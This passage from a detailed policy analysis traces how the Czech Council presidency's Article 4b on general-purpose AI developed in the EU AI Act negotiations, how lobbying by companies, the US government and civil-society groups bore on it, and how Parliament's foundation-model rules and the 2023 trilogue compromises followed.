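The Czech text also removed the condition that a developer had to act only against "statistically significant trends" of misuse. Suppose the developer of a language model forbids its use for recruitment, then learns that the ten-person firm has built its CV-ranking tool on the model anyway. Under the French text, the developer would probably not have had to act, because misuse by one firm is hardly a trend. The Czech text would require it to take necessary and proportionate measures, such as closing the firm's account. How much it had to do would depend on the scale and seriousness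 of the misuse.

Small and medium-sized companies remained exempt unless they had "partner" or "linked" enterprises, the EU's terms for companies connected by certain ownership or control ties. Czechia wanted to prevent a large company from avoiding the rules by selling its model through a small company.

| Question | French text and July draft | September draft | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which requirements apply to the system? | Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15, and most of 13 | Articles 8 to 15, as adapted by the Commission | As in September |
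| When do they apply? | With the rest of the law | Once the implementing act applies | As in September |
| When must the developer assess and register the system? | With the rest of the law | With the rest of the law | Once the implementing act applies |
| When must a developer that has opted out act against misuse? | When there is a significant trend | When it learns of misuse | As in September |

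The third row shows a mistake in the September draft, which would have required developers to assess their systems against requirements that might not exist yet. Czechia later corrected this. In the text that ambassadors approved, a Council of the EU note of 25 November, the developer's own duties also begin only with the implementing act. These include the conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity, the CE mark and monitoring after launch.

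### What would apply in the meantime

The Commission had to adopt the implementing act within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Developers' duties would start only when the act began to apply. The article had no fallback if the Commission missed its deadline, so the requirements would not apply until then.

Some rules applied regardless of the implementing act. The law's bans and transparency rules covered general-purpose AI, and developers had to give companies that used their systems in high-risk products the information they needed to comply. The Commission could specify this information in another implementing act, but the duty applied even without one.

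This might have been the most useful part of the text for the recruitment firm. The firm could have asked the developer about the training data as soon as the law applied, even if the Commission was still working on the requirements. But the developer would not yet have had to test its model for bias or write technical documentation, and if it had never done either, it would have had little to hand over. The developer could also have refused to share trade secrets, as under the French text.

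If the Commission had been late, the firm would have had all the duties of a provider once the rules on high-risk systems applied, while the model's developer would only have had to answer the firm's questions. Slovenia had proposed something fairly close to this a year earlier, but without requiring the developer to answer.

In its explanation of the September draft, Czechia also promised that the Commission would carry out a detailed impact assessment before adapting the requirements. The Council repeated the promise in November and added a consultation. Article 4b requires neither an impact assessment nor a consultation, though under one of the recitals the Commission should consult experts, affected groups or the public "as appropriate" when it needs wider expertise.

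### What governments said about the articles

Belgium commented on these articles on 10 October, in the Council of the European Union's *BE comments on 2nd part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022). It did not object to regulating general-purpose AI or to the implementing act. It supported a Danish proposal to amend the details, and most of its suggestions would have made the rules more useful to companies further along the value chain.

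For example, Belgium wanted to oblige the Commission to specify within 18 months what information developers must share, rather than just allow it to. It also suggested that if trade secrets prevented a developer from sharing something, its customers could rely on what the developer had entered in the EU's database of AI systems. Only the authorities would see the sensitive material, and the customers would not have to repeat the whole conformity assessment. This would have saved the recruitment firm a lot of work, but the firm would have had to trust the developer's assessment and might still not have learned how the model treats women's CVs.

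Belgium also wanted the Commission to consider how responsibilities were distributed in the value chain and most of the law's criteria for adding high-risk uses. These criteria include how widely people use a system, how much harm it has caused, and whether the people affected can avoid it.

Czechia adopted some of this in its fourth compromise text, which it explained in a Council of the EU note of 19 October. The text added the "specificities of the AI value chain" to the things the Commission had to consider. It also clarified, as Belgium and Denmark had asked, that developers of general-purpose AI could follow voluntary codes of conduct and take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. Czechia did not add the criteria about harm or make the rules on information sharing compulsory. Belgium's solution for trade secrets is also missing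 from the agreed article.

Belgium's comments show that at least two governments were working to improve the articles, and neither asked to delete them. The comments do not show what the other 25 governments thought.

Several other governments commented that month, but on the half of the draft that didn't cover general-purpose AI, so it means little that they didn't mention it. The Netherlands came closest to raising the subject when it pointed out, in the Council of the European Union's *NL comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), that a provider cannot always know how customers will use its system. Estonia had said much the same about GPT-3. But the Dutch made this point because they wanted to delete the new test for minor outputs, and they thought a law based on purposes was clear enough.

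In *FI comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (Council of the European Union, 2022), Finland preferred implementing acts to delegated acts for updating the list of high-risk uses. But it thought implementing acts were the wrong instrument for explaining when an output was minor, and asked for guidelines instead. Finland did not apply this reasoning to general-purpose AI in its comments. If it had, it might have objected to leaving so much to the Commission.

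Ireland asked in the Council of the European Union's *IE comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022) what would happen if customers fed bad examples to a system that keeps learning after its sale. It thought such a system should be assessed again. The same question could arise when a firm adapts someone else's language model, though Ireland did not make that connection. Hungary's requests, in the Council of the European Union's *HU comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), had less to do with general-purpose AI. For example, Hungary wanted systems to log the data people enter and all emotion recognition to count as high-risk.

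### Whether the change weakened the French rules

The Czech draft arguably favoured large companies. The French draft had set out what developers must do, but the Czech draft left that for the Commission to decide later. Large companies would have had up to 18 more months to persuade the Commission that a requirement was not feasible, and they had far more experts to send to such discussions than a ten-person recruitment firm. Article 4b also required the Commission to consider technical feasibility and the market, but did not mention the people whom a faulty system might harm. A recital called for "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, but it could only guide the Commission's interpretation.

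Some companies were unhappy with the adopted text, however. Bitkom (2022), an association of German digital companies, wrote that legislators should not leave such a central question to the EU's administration, given the possible consequences for companies. A known rule, even a strict one, would have been easier for developers to plan for. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reported that the US government also still opposed risk-management duties for all developers after seeing Czechia's September draft.

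In some ways the Czech text was stricter than the French one. It allowed the Commission to apply every high-risk requirement, and it made opting out harder. In October Czechia also added fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose AI, after mistakenly leaving the fines out of the September draft. If the Commission had adapted the requirements conscientiously, developers might have been able to follow them, whereas the French text might have required tests for uses that nobody could list.

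The rules would not necessarily have started later. The rest of the law would also have applied only after a transition period, so the Commission might have finished in time if it kept to schedule. But Czechia certainly postponed the decision about how strict to be. Article 4b kept the principle that developers have duties of their own, a large change from Slovenia's exemption. The agreed text left open whether the developer of a language model would have to do more or less than France had proposed.

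### The Commission's part

The Commission had an obvious reason to want this change, which would have given it the power to write the detailed rules. It had also been sceptical about separate rules for general-purpose AI, and an implementing act would have let it keep them light. It attended the working party and could have suggested the idea to Czechia there or in private.

There is little sign that the implementing act came from the Commission. Czechia said it had drafted the September articles from the governments' comments, and did not mention the Commission as a source. In the same document, it did credit the Commission for wording in Article 41, which deals with technical specifications the Commission can adopt when there are no suitable standards. That wording came from a Commission non-paper written for the talks on a machinery law. The non-paper also led to a small change in October,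 when Czechia moved a reference to technical standards from Article 4b to a recital. Czechia's willingness to credit the Commission's wording makes its silence about the implementing act slightly more informative, but a written document would have been easier to cite than a conversation.

The governments had their own reasons to like the idea. In the note of 25 November, the Council of the EU explained that an implementing act would let them "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. This was roughly right, since a large enough majority of national officials on the committee could block the Commission's draft, though they could not write their own. Parliament would have no vote. A government that was unsure about regulating language models could therefore support Article 4b in December and negotiate the details later, with fewer participants.

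The idea also fits Czechia's earlier position. In October 2021 it had suggested deleting the rules on high-risk systems unless the Commission could prove they were necessary. Asking for an impact assessment before applying those rules to general-purpose AI was a milder version of the same request. Czechia had also already used implementing acts to settle two other disputes in July. Most likely, it reused that method for a question that governments could not answer in time, whether or not somebody in the Commission encouraged it.

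### Approval, ChatGPT and adoption

The working party discussed the fourth draft on 25 October and 8 November, and Czechia then prepared the final version. On 18 November the ambassadors agreed unanimously to send it to ministers without changes, although Germany stated that it still wanted improvements. The Council's note to ministers, which includes Articles 4a to 4c in full, is dated 25 November.

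OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, on 30 November, and ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December. Bitkom's complaint about the adopted text shows that the ministers kept the implementing act. Czechia had first proposed it more than two months before ChatGPT came out, and France had proposed duties for developers four months before that.

The unanimous vote was on the whole law, so it does not show that every government liked Article 4b. Some may have accepted it because they cared more about national security or the definition of AI, or because they expected to vote again on the implementing act. ChatGPT came too late to influence the governments' decision to regulate general-purpose AI, but it could still have affected the rules, because under the agreed text the Commission would have decided what developers had to do after millions of people had started using a chatbot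 built on a language model.

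## What companies, the US government and civil society asked for in 2022

The French draft of May 2022 put duties on some of the world's largest companies. Over the next six months those companies, their trade associations and the US government tried to remove or weaken the duties, while campaign groups tried to strengthen them. Nobody got everything they wanted in the text that ministers adopted in December, but several of them got something they had asked for.

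Governments also disagreed about the French text. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show considerable debate, with some governments welcoming the text and others saying that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". Schyns adds that the Commission by then supported defining these systems and including them in the law. So the Commission probably didn't oppose France's idea at the 17 May meeting, and was probably describing an earlier position when it said it saw no need for a definition.

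### The evidence on company lobbying

Most of the evidence comes from Schyns's report for Corporate Europe Observatory. Schyns used the Council minutes, documents from freedom of information requests to the Commission, interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts, and the lobby meetings that members of the European Parliament had disclosed.

By mid-January 2023, according to Schyns, members had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 different lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings and civil society groups for 13 per cent. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

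These figures cover every aspect of AI, and most members do not have to report their meetings. The figures also don't cover the Council, so they don't help explain its text. Council diplomats do not have to declare whom they meet, and the French and Czech representations, which chaired the talks, did not answer Schyns's request for comment. Companies certainly approached governments. Facebook, for example, told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the law. But no public record shows how often companies and governments were in contact or what they said.

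Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, so its conclusions need more caution than the documents it quotes. Those documents are good evidence of what companies wanted from the Commission, but much weaker evidence of what influenced the governments.

### Google, Microsoft and their associations

In April 2022, before the French text came out, Google vice-president Marian Croak said at a conference that the law needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of "users, deployers and providers". Google wanted the company that adapts a model for a high-risk task to do the compliance work.

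After France published its articles, Google told the Commission that they "completely" shifted the burden to the developers of general-purpose AI. This was an exaggeration, because a ten-person firm building a recruitment tool would still have had all the duties of a provider. In a paper of 11 July, which Schyns also obtained, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that it would be difficult or impossible for them to meet the rules on data, transparency and "human governance" (probably human oversight). France had left human oversight off its list, but Czechia put it back in September, so the draft moved away from Google's position on this point.

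Schyns also quotes an open letter to the Czech presidency in which Microsoft saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. The same sentences appear in the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), sent to three Czech ministers on 7 November on behalf of companies and academics. Microsoft may have signed this letter or sent a similar one, but in either case others shared its position.

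The Confederation wanted to return to the Commission's original approach, under which whoever gives a system its purpose becomes the provider. It argued that developers have a commercial interest in helping their customers comply, and said this was the Commission's own reason for recital 60, which only encouraged suppliers to cooperate. As a concession, it suggested that a company using a model for a high-risk purpose could have a legal right to demand a written agreement on the developer's share of the work. But the right would apply only if the developer had agreed to supply the model for that purpose, so a developer could avoid it by refusing.

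The trade associations went further in public. On 27 September, BSA (2022), a software industry group that Microsoft founded, led a statement by ten associations urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI altogether. Their argument about small companies is hard to assess. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small firms in its network to sign. The Alliance advised them not to, because it thought they would gain nothing from leaving developers out of the law.

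Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. It said that its sponsors have no vote and that it forms its positions with its start-up members. It also said that many European start-ups would face the duties. However, both the French and Czech texts exempted most companies with fewer than 250 employees. Small companies were more likely to need the developer's help, as the recruitment firm did.

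### OpenAI's paper of September 2022

OpenAI had more at stake than most companies because GPT-3 was its main product and the usual example of general-purpose AI. In June 2022, three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. They worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to the official record, which Perrigo obtained for Time magazine (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation would look like.

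In September, OpenAI gave Commission and Council officials a fuller answer in a seven-page paper, which a spokesperson later said policymakers had requested. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways. It described at length its measures against misuse, such as banning images of specific individuals, and worried that the proposed wording might "inadvertently" make all its general-purpose systems high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate".

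Whether the Council met this request depends on how one reads the agreed text. It did not label GPT-3 a high-risk system, but it would have applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system with possible high-risk uses. A lawyer could call this a different category, though OpenAI would have had to do much of the same work.

OpenAI also wanted to exclude some minor uses in sensitive areas, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check. Leufer told Perrigo that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Czechia's July draft in the Council, which came before OpenAI's paper, already excluded systems whose output played only a minor part in a decision. Perrigo judges OpenAI's success by the version of the law that Parliament approved in June 2023, so the article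 is not evidence that the company changed the Council's text.

### The US non-paper

The US government also opposed the French articles. In its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, which is mostly about other subjects, such as cooperation between police forces and the definition of AI, it asked Czechia to reconsider who should be responsible for general-purpose systems. According to the paper, it would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for all their developers to meet the law's risk-management duties.

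Open Future listed the paper under 24 October, but Schyns says that the US shared it in September. The US had seen only the first half of Czechia's September draft, and the articles on general-purpose AI were in the second half. It was therefore objecting to the French version of those articles. It asked for changes "when modifying these articles", so it expected Czechia to revise them.

The U.S. government recommended deleting Article 4c if it forced developers to disclose trade secrets. Article 4c contained no such duty. It was the opt-out, so deleting it would have hurt American companies, which the recommendation was probably meant to help, by removing their main way of avoiding the rules.

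The paper also shares some unusual wording with the Czech industry letter. Both object that the French articles would impose "certain AI Act requirements" on developers "without a risk-based justification", in sentences with nearly the same structure. One was probably based on the other, or both on a text that an industry group had circulated. The shared wording is better evidence of a link between the US government's position and industry's than their agreement alone, but it doesn't show that Czechia accepted the argument from either.

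### Risks that a supplier cannot see

The best argument on this side was that a developer often cannot know how people use its system. The high-risk rules require a provider to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. But as the U.S. government pointed out, the developer of a general-purpose system may have "limited visibility" of where and how customers use it. In the recruitment example, the developer never sees who applied or how the people hired performed, so it cannot check whether the tool has been turning down good candidates.

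The Czech industry letter added that customers might build hundreds or thousands of products on one model, and that predicting misuse is already hard for a product with a single purpose. Some supporters of regulation accepted this, including Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He thought that careful design could not guarantee that a model would be fair in every product built with it.

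Ten civil-society organisations, including FLI, set out the opposing view on 25 October in an open letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They accepted that whoever decides how a model is used should handle human oversight, logs and any tests specific to that use. But they argued that customers have gaps in their knowledge too. The recruitment firm does not control the model, does not know why the developer designed it as it did, and could not examine its vast training data even with full access. They also made FLI's point that one fault in a model could spread to hundreds of products.

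Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, described a similar case in its November 2022 brief, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company asks job applicants for writing samples and pays for access to a language model to summarise them. It also fine-tunes the model, training it further on samples from earlier applicants. Like the recruitment firm, the company cannot document the original training data. The developer cannot check the samples used for fine-tuning and does not know enough about the hiring process to test the summaries or plan human oversight. Neither company could comply if the law gave it all the duties.

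The suppliers' argument is a good reason not to make developers responsible for everything. It was somewhat persuasive against France's text, which asked them to consider every possible high-risk use. But a developer does not need to see the supermarket's job applicants to describe its training data or to test whether its model scores women's CVs lower than men's. OpenAI's paper also weakens the argument a little, because a company that enforces rules on how customers use its system must have some way to find out what those customers do.

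### Who wanted duties for developers

Most of the organisations that signed the October letter were digital rights or civil liberties groups, including Access Now, European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Panoptykon from Poland and Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands. FLI published the letter and probably contributed a good deal to it, since its definition of general-purpose AI comes from a paper by Uuk and other FLI researchers. But the *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* is about harms that had already happened, not about AI escaping human control. It lists cases of general-purpose systems spreading extremist content, encouraging self-harm, showing bias against Muslims and revealing personal data.

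Other supporters of the change had different reasons. The European Digital SME Alliance did not want small companies to do their suppliers' compliance work. ALLAI had made a similar point, which FLI quoted in its May paper. Mozilla shared this concern and also wanted to keep AI research open to outsiders. Companies could support duties for OpenAI because they wanted cheaper compliance, and civil liberties groups because they feared discrimination, even if they had no view on much more advanced AI.

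The coalition grew after ministers adopted their text. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* reports on a later brief by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and other organisations, with more than 50 signatories. They recommended the Council's broad definition so that the law would not cover only chatbots and large language models.

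However, the October letter is weak evidence that its signatories influenced the Council. They addressed it to members of Parliament and acknowledged that Parliament and the Council had both already proposed rules. They wanted developers to meet all the main high-risk requirements, including those that France had left out. A month earlier, Czechia had already made the whole chapter of requirements the starting point, though it let the Commission adapt them. The signatories also wanted the law itself to set the duties, but the Council's text did not do this.

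Civil society did approach the governments directly on other matters. On 17 October a group of organisations wrote to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech minister for digitisation, and the other telecoms ministers. In their letter, *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), they complained that the draft lacked essential protections for fundamental rights.

Mozilla's brief is dated 24 November, six days after the ambassadors agreed on the text. It criticised the opt-out, which Mozilla thought would leave the work to developers' customers. This was a fair worry, though the conditions for opting out were stricter than Mozilla suggested. Mozilla could accept an implementing act if the law gave the Commission a clear mandate. It warned that without one, the companies with the most money for lobbying might weaken the rules out of public view.

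### The objection on behalf of open-source developers

In August 2022, Engler made the best-known case for open-source developers in Brookings' *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). Engler argued that people who publish a model for free would face legal risks under the French text and might not publish. Only a few organisations could afford to train such models, so having fewer free ones would give large companies more power. Researchers would also lose models they could inspect. They had used open models to study how bias arises, for instance, which is much harder when a company only offers access through an API.

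Engler's main example was Bloom, a 46-language model that more than 900 researchers had built together. They had trained it on a French government supercomputer, so it was more exposed to EU law than most models. The French government, which had drafted the new duties, had therefore helped to produce a model that might have to meet them.

Engler thought the exceptions in the text did little to help open-source developers. One covered systems used only for research, but most open-source developers want people to use what they build. Another required developers to ban misuse and act against it, which they cannot do once thousands of people have downloaded a copy. Engler did not mention the exemption for small and medium-sized companies, which would have protected some open-source developers, though it is less clear whether it would have covered a project like Bloom.

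Engler preferred the Council's earlier Slovenian text. Lilian Edwards had criticised that text for leaving small companies with all the work, but her criticism is weaker for open-source models, because those companies can examine and change them. The article discloses that Google gives money to Brookings and says that donors did not influence it. Like Engler, Google did not want duties for developers, but Engler's argument also favoured models that would compete with Google's.

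Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. If they don't keep records, the recruitment firm cannot reconstruct them later, even with full access to the model. Bender also worried that a law regulating only commercial uses would not cover private individuals who download a model to flood websites with abuse. Engler said in VentureBeat's *EU AI Act’s possible open source regulation sparks Twitter debate* that the proposed duties would not stop such people, because even a well-built model can be used harmfully.

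BSA and its partners also used the open-source argument, but less carefully. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) quotes their claim that everyone involved in writing code that might eventually lead to a general-purpose system would have to comply. But the law placed its duties on providers, and a volunteer who fixed an error in someone else's code would hardly count as one.

Mozilla suggested a compromise in which open-source developers who did not sell their model as a service would be exempt if they published the information other companies needed to comply. This would have addressed Bender's point about documentation, at least for developers who wanted the exemption. The Council did not adopt the proposal, and its agreed definition still included open-source systems.

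### Other ways to divide the work

Most of the campaigners' proposals split the duties between the developer and its customer. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that dividing duties was more complicated than the drafts assumed. Their paper for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, described seven ways companies might build AI together. They wanted the law to specify who the provider was in each of the common ones. For developers of general-purpose models, they recommended a voluntary code of conduct. This would spare developers impossible duties, but the recruitment firm could not use it to force a reluctant developer to answer questions.

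In November, Engler proposed a much stricter rule in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022). A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use would have to give the customer the model itself, with documents about its data and training. The customer would then have everything it needed to test and change the model, so the law could make the customer responsible for the whole product.

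This would have solved the recruitment firm's information problem, because the firm could test as many pairs of CVs as it liked without paying for each one, and the model would not change unexpectedly. But a company with ten employees might not have the computers to run a large model or the experts to correct it. The October letter made a similar point about customers in general. OpenAI, which sold access to GPT-3 without handing over the model, would have had to change its business or give up high-risk customers. Engler also admitted that spreading copies of powerful models would probably make malicious uses slightly worse.

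None of these proposals became the Council's solution. Bitkom, the German industry association, suggested another after ministers had adopted their text. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), dated 14 December, Bitkom wanted developers to be allowed to permit a high-risk use if the customer agreed in writing to take on the developer's duties. In return, the developer would have to supply the necessary information. A large customer could negotiate over such a clause, but the recruitment firm would probably find it in the standard terms.

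### Comparing the requests with the agreed text

Several of these requests came too late to explain the Council's position. Czechia introduced the implementing act on 23 September and made only small changes to the articles on general-purpose AI after that.

| Who asked, and when | Request | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Google, July | No high-risk duties for developers | Duties, once the Commission had adapted them |
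| Engler, August | No duties for publishing open-source models | Open-source models included |
| OpenAI, September | Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No high-risk label, but adapted high-risk requirements |
| US government, September | Reconsider developers' risk-management duties | Left to the Commission |
| BSA and partners, 27 September | Leave general-purpose AI out of the law | Included |
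| Ten civil-society groups, 25 October | Apply all the main high-risk requirements | All could apply, but the Commission would adapt them |
| Czech industry, 7 November | Do not leave key questions to implementing acts | Left to an implementing act |
| Mozilla, 24 November | Exempt non-commercial open-source systems that share information | No such exemption |
| BusinessEurope, 30 November | Carry out an impact assessment | Promised, but not required by the article |

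Schyns concludes that the lobbying "generated the desired results", because the Council postponed the decision on what developers would have to do. Companies did benefit from the delay, and they might have faced stricter rules if they had not lobbied. But they had asked the Council to leave general-purpose AI out, and it stayed in. Many of them also disliked the delay. In September 2023 Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) still asked negotiators to delete all three of the Council's articles. By then Parliament had produced a version that Microsoft preferred, so the request does not prove that Microsoft saw the 2022 text as a defeat at the time, but it is still hard to describe the articles as what Microsoft had wanted.

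Industry had more success with other parts of the law. BusinessEurope (2022), which represents national business federations, praised the Council's work on the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems, but was "gravely troubled" by the overall direction.

On 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, BusinessEurope published a statement calling for an impact assessment on general-purpose AI, in consultation with everyone affected. The Council promised both an assessment and a consultation, but these promises do not show that BusinessEurope won a concession, because both plans predated its statement. Czechia had promised the impact assessment in September, and the consultation was in the note sent to ministers on 25 November.

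The late date of BusinessEurope's request does not rule out influence, because the federation or its members could have asked privately months before. But even if BusinessEurope had made the same request in August, Czechia, which had doubted the high-risk rules since 2021, might have promised the assessment anyway. Crediting the federation or its members with the promise would require more specific evidence, such as a government's comment that repeated their wording or an official's recollection of where the idea came from.

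## Parliament, ChatGPT and what survived into the final law

Parliament had not agreed on its position on the AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but several of its members had already proposed covering general-purpose AI. Like the Council, they started from AI systems and their high-risk uses. In 2023 Parliament shifted its focus to the trained models underlying those systems, which the final law also regulates.

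### Parliament before ChatGPT

In the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), dated 20 April, the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, rejected an exemption for general-purpose AI. They wrote in its explanatory statement that the law should not exclude any type of AI system in advance, "including general purpose AI". They were probably responding to Slovenia's Article 52a, though they did not name it. About three weeks later, France proposed deleting the article.

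The statement did not call for separate duties for developers. Benifei and Tudorache wanted to let providers that could not comply "for objective reasons" share the responsibilities with their users by agreement. This would not have helped the ten-person recruitment firm much, because a large developer could have refused to sign.

Seven months before ChatGPT came out, Parliament's negotiators also wanted to add "AI authors" to the list of high-risk uses. These were systems intended to write complex text, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers, that people would mistake for human work. OpenAI could have argued that GPT-3 fell outside this category because it was intended for any text task, not this one in particular.

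Other members had until 1 June to propose changes. The lead committees received more than 3,300 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022), and debated them on 30 June, as Agence Europe reported. One amendment, recorded by the monitoring site Parltrack (2022), would have added a recital on "suppliers of general purpose AI systems", numbered 70a like Slovenia's recital on the subject. FLI's workshop for parliamentary assistants, held a few weeks before the deadline, could have prompted some of the amendments, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

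The Legal Affairs Committee went furthest. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, drafted its opinion, which the committee approved by 17 votes to one on 5 September, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). Such opinions are only advice to the lead committees.

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) closely follows France's May proposal in its definition of a general-purpose AI system and in its requirements for the system's original developer, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, instructions, accuracy and security. The committee added duties to design the system for human oversight and to assess foreseeable misuse. A company that adapted the system to a specific purpose would also become a provider. Unlike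 France, the committee did not let developers avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses, and it did not exempt small companies.

However, the drafting left two large gaps. The developer had to share information with a "new provider", but the cross-reference pointed, probably by mistake, to companies that sell open-source AI instead of those that adapt a general-purpose system. The committee also wrote that suppliers of software, including "general purpose application programming interfaces (API)", should not count as providers. OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an API, so it could have claimed that it had no duties. The committee may only have meant to exempt firms that supply the connection between two programs, but it did not explain how the exemption fitted with the new duties.

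The committee also exempted open-source AI until somebody put it into service or charged for it, as Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022) noted on 12 September. The Council never adopted such an exemption, but the final law has one for open-source models.

### From AI authors to foundation models

In February 2023 Tudorache was still telling Reuters that the law would not cover generative AI in depth. A month later, he and Benifei proposed to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* presents this as part of Parliament's response to ChatGPT. The proposal was a version of the rule on AI authors that they had put forward 11 months earlier, though the public attention probably gave it new force. Voss objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk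 that are not risky at all".

By April the negotiators had a different plan. Their *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* added an Article 28b for "foundational models", which people can adapt to many tasks, and excluded "simple multi-purpose AI systems". The Council's text could cover a speech recogniser used by courts and call centres, but this proposal would not have.

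The April draft did not depend on high-risk uses. The developer of a foundation model would have to:

- reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts
- check its data sources for bias
- test the model throughout its development
- give companies that build on the model the documentation they need
- register the model in an EU database.

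Under the draft, a developer selling access through an API would have had to keep helping its customers for as long as they used the service, unless it gave them the model and enough information to comply on their own. The recruitment firm could therefore have asked the developer for help when an update changed its scores. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. The draft also required them to identify their business customers and randomly check what those customers were doing, which would have partly addressed the complaint that suppliers cannot see how people use their models.

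Corporate Europe Observatory says lobbying led to the move away from high-risk rules for all general-purpose AI. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI in March 2023, the most of any month that year up to October. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that Parliament's new position was "much less broad than the previous work on general-purpose systems". Companies preferred rules that covered fewer products, but Article 28b was far from what they had asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, though he later took this back.

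Parliament adopted its position, including Article 28b, on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue took place the same day.

### How long the Council's text lasted

The Council's negotiators brought Article 4b to the trilogues. When Spain, which held the presidency, began to discuss rules for models, it kept the article.

Spain set out possible compromises in a 17 October note to ambassadors, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023). Some were new, such as outside testing of "very capable" foundation models and extra duties for general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million other users. But Spain kept the main ideas of the 2022 text under the heading "Avoiding loopholes in the risk-based approach". Every provider of a general-purpose system would have to state whether customers could use it for high-risk purposes. If the provider excluded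 such uses, it would have to detect and prevent them. If it allowed some, the system would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each, and the Commission could adapt those requirements through implementing acts.

The following month France, Germany and Italy tried to stop the binding rules on models. Their non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, argued that the risks lie in how people use AI systems, "rather than in the technology itself". They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias. They called this "mandatory self-regulation", because the model cards would be compulsory. But there would be no sanctions at first, and the EU would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the codes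 without correcting the problem. The governments also opposed stricter rules for the most powerful models.

France had drafted the first binding duties for developers only 18 months earlier. That 2022 text covered systems, and the three governments still thought that regulating general-purpose systems fitted the law better than regulating models, so France's position had changed less than it might seem. But France also had a new interest to protect, because strict duties on developers would no longer fall almost entirely on foreign companies. Corporate Europe Observatory points to Mistral AI, a French developer of language models founded in May 2023, whose co-founding adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister.

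Spain's next compromise, dated 28 November, gave the three governments part of what they wanted. This second note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), proposed letting developers show compliance by following codes of practice. In October, Spain had already suggested a voluntary code for the most capable models, so the idea did not originate in the non-paper. Spain kept binding duties for all general-purpose AI models and added stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could seriously affect society as a whole.

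The same compromise contained a provisional "Article Z" for general-purpose AI systems. A provider whose system could be used directly for a high-risk purpose would have to list those uses and meet the high-risk requirements as adapted by the Commission. The Commission would adapt them through an implementing act, with the same deadline and criteria as in Czechia's Article 4b. The core of the Council's text was therefore still part of the negotiations less than two weeks before the deal, a year after ChatGPT came out.

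Negotiators reached that deal in December. The final law has no equivalent of Article Z, possibly because developers would have faced two sets of rules, one for the model and another for the system built on it. Spain had warned in October that regulating risks at both levels could place a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small ones.

The rules on models also changed in the last days. The November text presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual computer calculations). A later draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, lowered the threshold to 10^25 to cover more models, and removed a separate test based on the number of business users. It also limited the duty to evaluate models to those with systemic risk, and exempted most open-source models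 from some duties. The edits in the draft are marked as changes to a "Commission compromise proposal", so by the end of 2023 the Commission, which had once seen no need to define general-purpose AI, was helping to write the rules.

### Article 4b and the 2024 law

The two sets of rules have less in common than their names suggest.

| | The Council's text of 2022 | The law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
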